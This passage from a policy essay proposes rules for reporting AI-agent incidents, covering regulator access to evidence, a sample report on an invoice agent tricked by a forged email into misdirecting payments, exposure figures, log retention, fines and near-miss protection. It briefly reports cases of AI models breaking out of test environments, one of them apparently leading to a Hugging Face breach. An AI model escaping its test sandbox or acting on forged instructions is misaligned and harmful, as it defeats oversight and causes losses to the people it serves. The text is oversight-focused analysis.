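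A government agency should be able to see the unredacted evidence. Anthropic worries that the details could speed up other developers. That is a reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from officials. The agency may lack METR's expertise, but it could hire METR or a similar group to do the review and report to it. The agency, not the company, would then decide what the reviewers could see.

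California has only part of such a system. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the companies write these summaries themselves, just as Anthropic wrote the August report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

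### What a better rule would require

A useful report has to let a reader work out what happened, how often it happens and where to find the evidence. Suppose a forger tricks the invoice agent into sending money to a new account. The report might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Events before, during and after | A forged email changed a supplier's bank details. The agent made 23 payments to the new account over nine days, then told the supplier it had paid. |
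| Harm | $31,000 lost, of which the bank recovered $4,000 |
| Versions | The model, the agent software and the date each last changed |
| Permissions and supervision | Payments up to $2,000 on auto-approve; clerks skimmed a daily list |
| Discovery | The supplier complained ten days after the first payment |
| Exposure | 10,000 bills that month, including 600 with changed bank details |
| Evidence | Session identifiers and the place where the company keeps the logs |
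| Response | Clerks now phone suppliers before accepting new bank details |

The rule should specify in advance which events companies must report. These could include any injury, any entry into a system without its owner's permission, any leak of personal data, and any loss above a set amount, perhaps $10,000. This would stop companies from reporting only the events they consider "important", as Apple did with disengagements. Companies would probably object that a fixed list will soon be out of date and that a low threshold will give officials too much paperwork. Revising the list every year would keep it current, and companies could report smaller losses as quarterly totals, much as the CPUC collects individual reports on long stoppages and fleet-wide figures on shorter ones.

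Exposure figures would prevent the problem that missing mileage caused in federal crash data. Abraham and colleagues had no equivalent of miles driven when they studied deepfakes, so they estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked deepfake software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic did better in its July disclosure, which said that six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed led to the three incidents, or about one run in 23,500. OpenAI's July announcement included no such figure, so we can't tell from the two accounts whose tests went wrong more often.

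Tasks vary much more than miles do, so exposure figures will be a poor way to compare an invoice agent with a programming agent. They can still show whether one agent is getting better or worse at the same work. Companies may consider their volume of business a secret, but they could give the regulator the exact number and publish a range.

Officials should be able to obtain the full logs on request, so companies must keep them. Anthropic took almost three months or longer to find its April incidents, so the evidence could have been lost if a rule had let it delete logs after 60 days. Sharing logs also carries serious risks, because they may contain customers' private data and a record of a successful attack could teach someone to repeat it. Anthropic planned to release only one lightly redacted transcript at first, to protect the affected organizations. Officials could read such logs on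 a secure system without taking copies, and request only sessions connected to an incident or chosen for an audit.

Penalties for omissions matter because the company usually knows more about an incident than anyone who reads its report. California's "short and plain statement" leaves more room to omit the worst part of an incident than the federal crash form gave Cruise. The size of the fine matters too. If one omission in ten is discovered, a maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of at most $100,000, which may be less than the cost of an embarrassing disclosure. A fine of up to 3% of turnover would be much harder to ignore.

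Heavy fines could also make companies slower to report, or lead their lawyers to remove anything uncertain. The rule should let companies file a preliminary report and correct it without penalty, and fine them only for leaving out facts they knew.

Companies that report near misses should be protected, not penalized. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI had shared those signs with a regulator, other developers could have searched their own records earlier. Anthropic started looking for its own incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found them within a day.

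American aviation has a model for this. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not extend to accidents or crimes. An AI company might still abuse a similar system by reporting a careless test as a near miss to escape punishment. The protection should therefore cover only the report. Regulators could not use it as evidence for a fine, but they could still act on what they found in the logs. The protection should also end if the company ignores the warning and the same fault later hurts someone.
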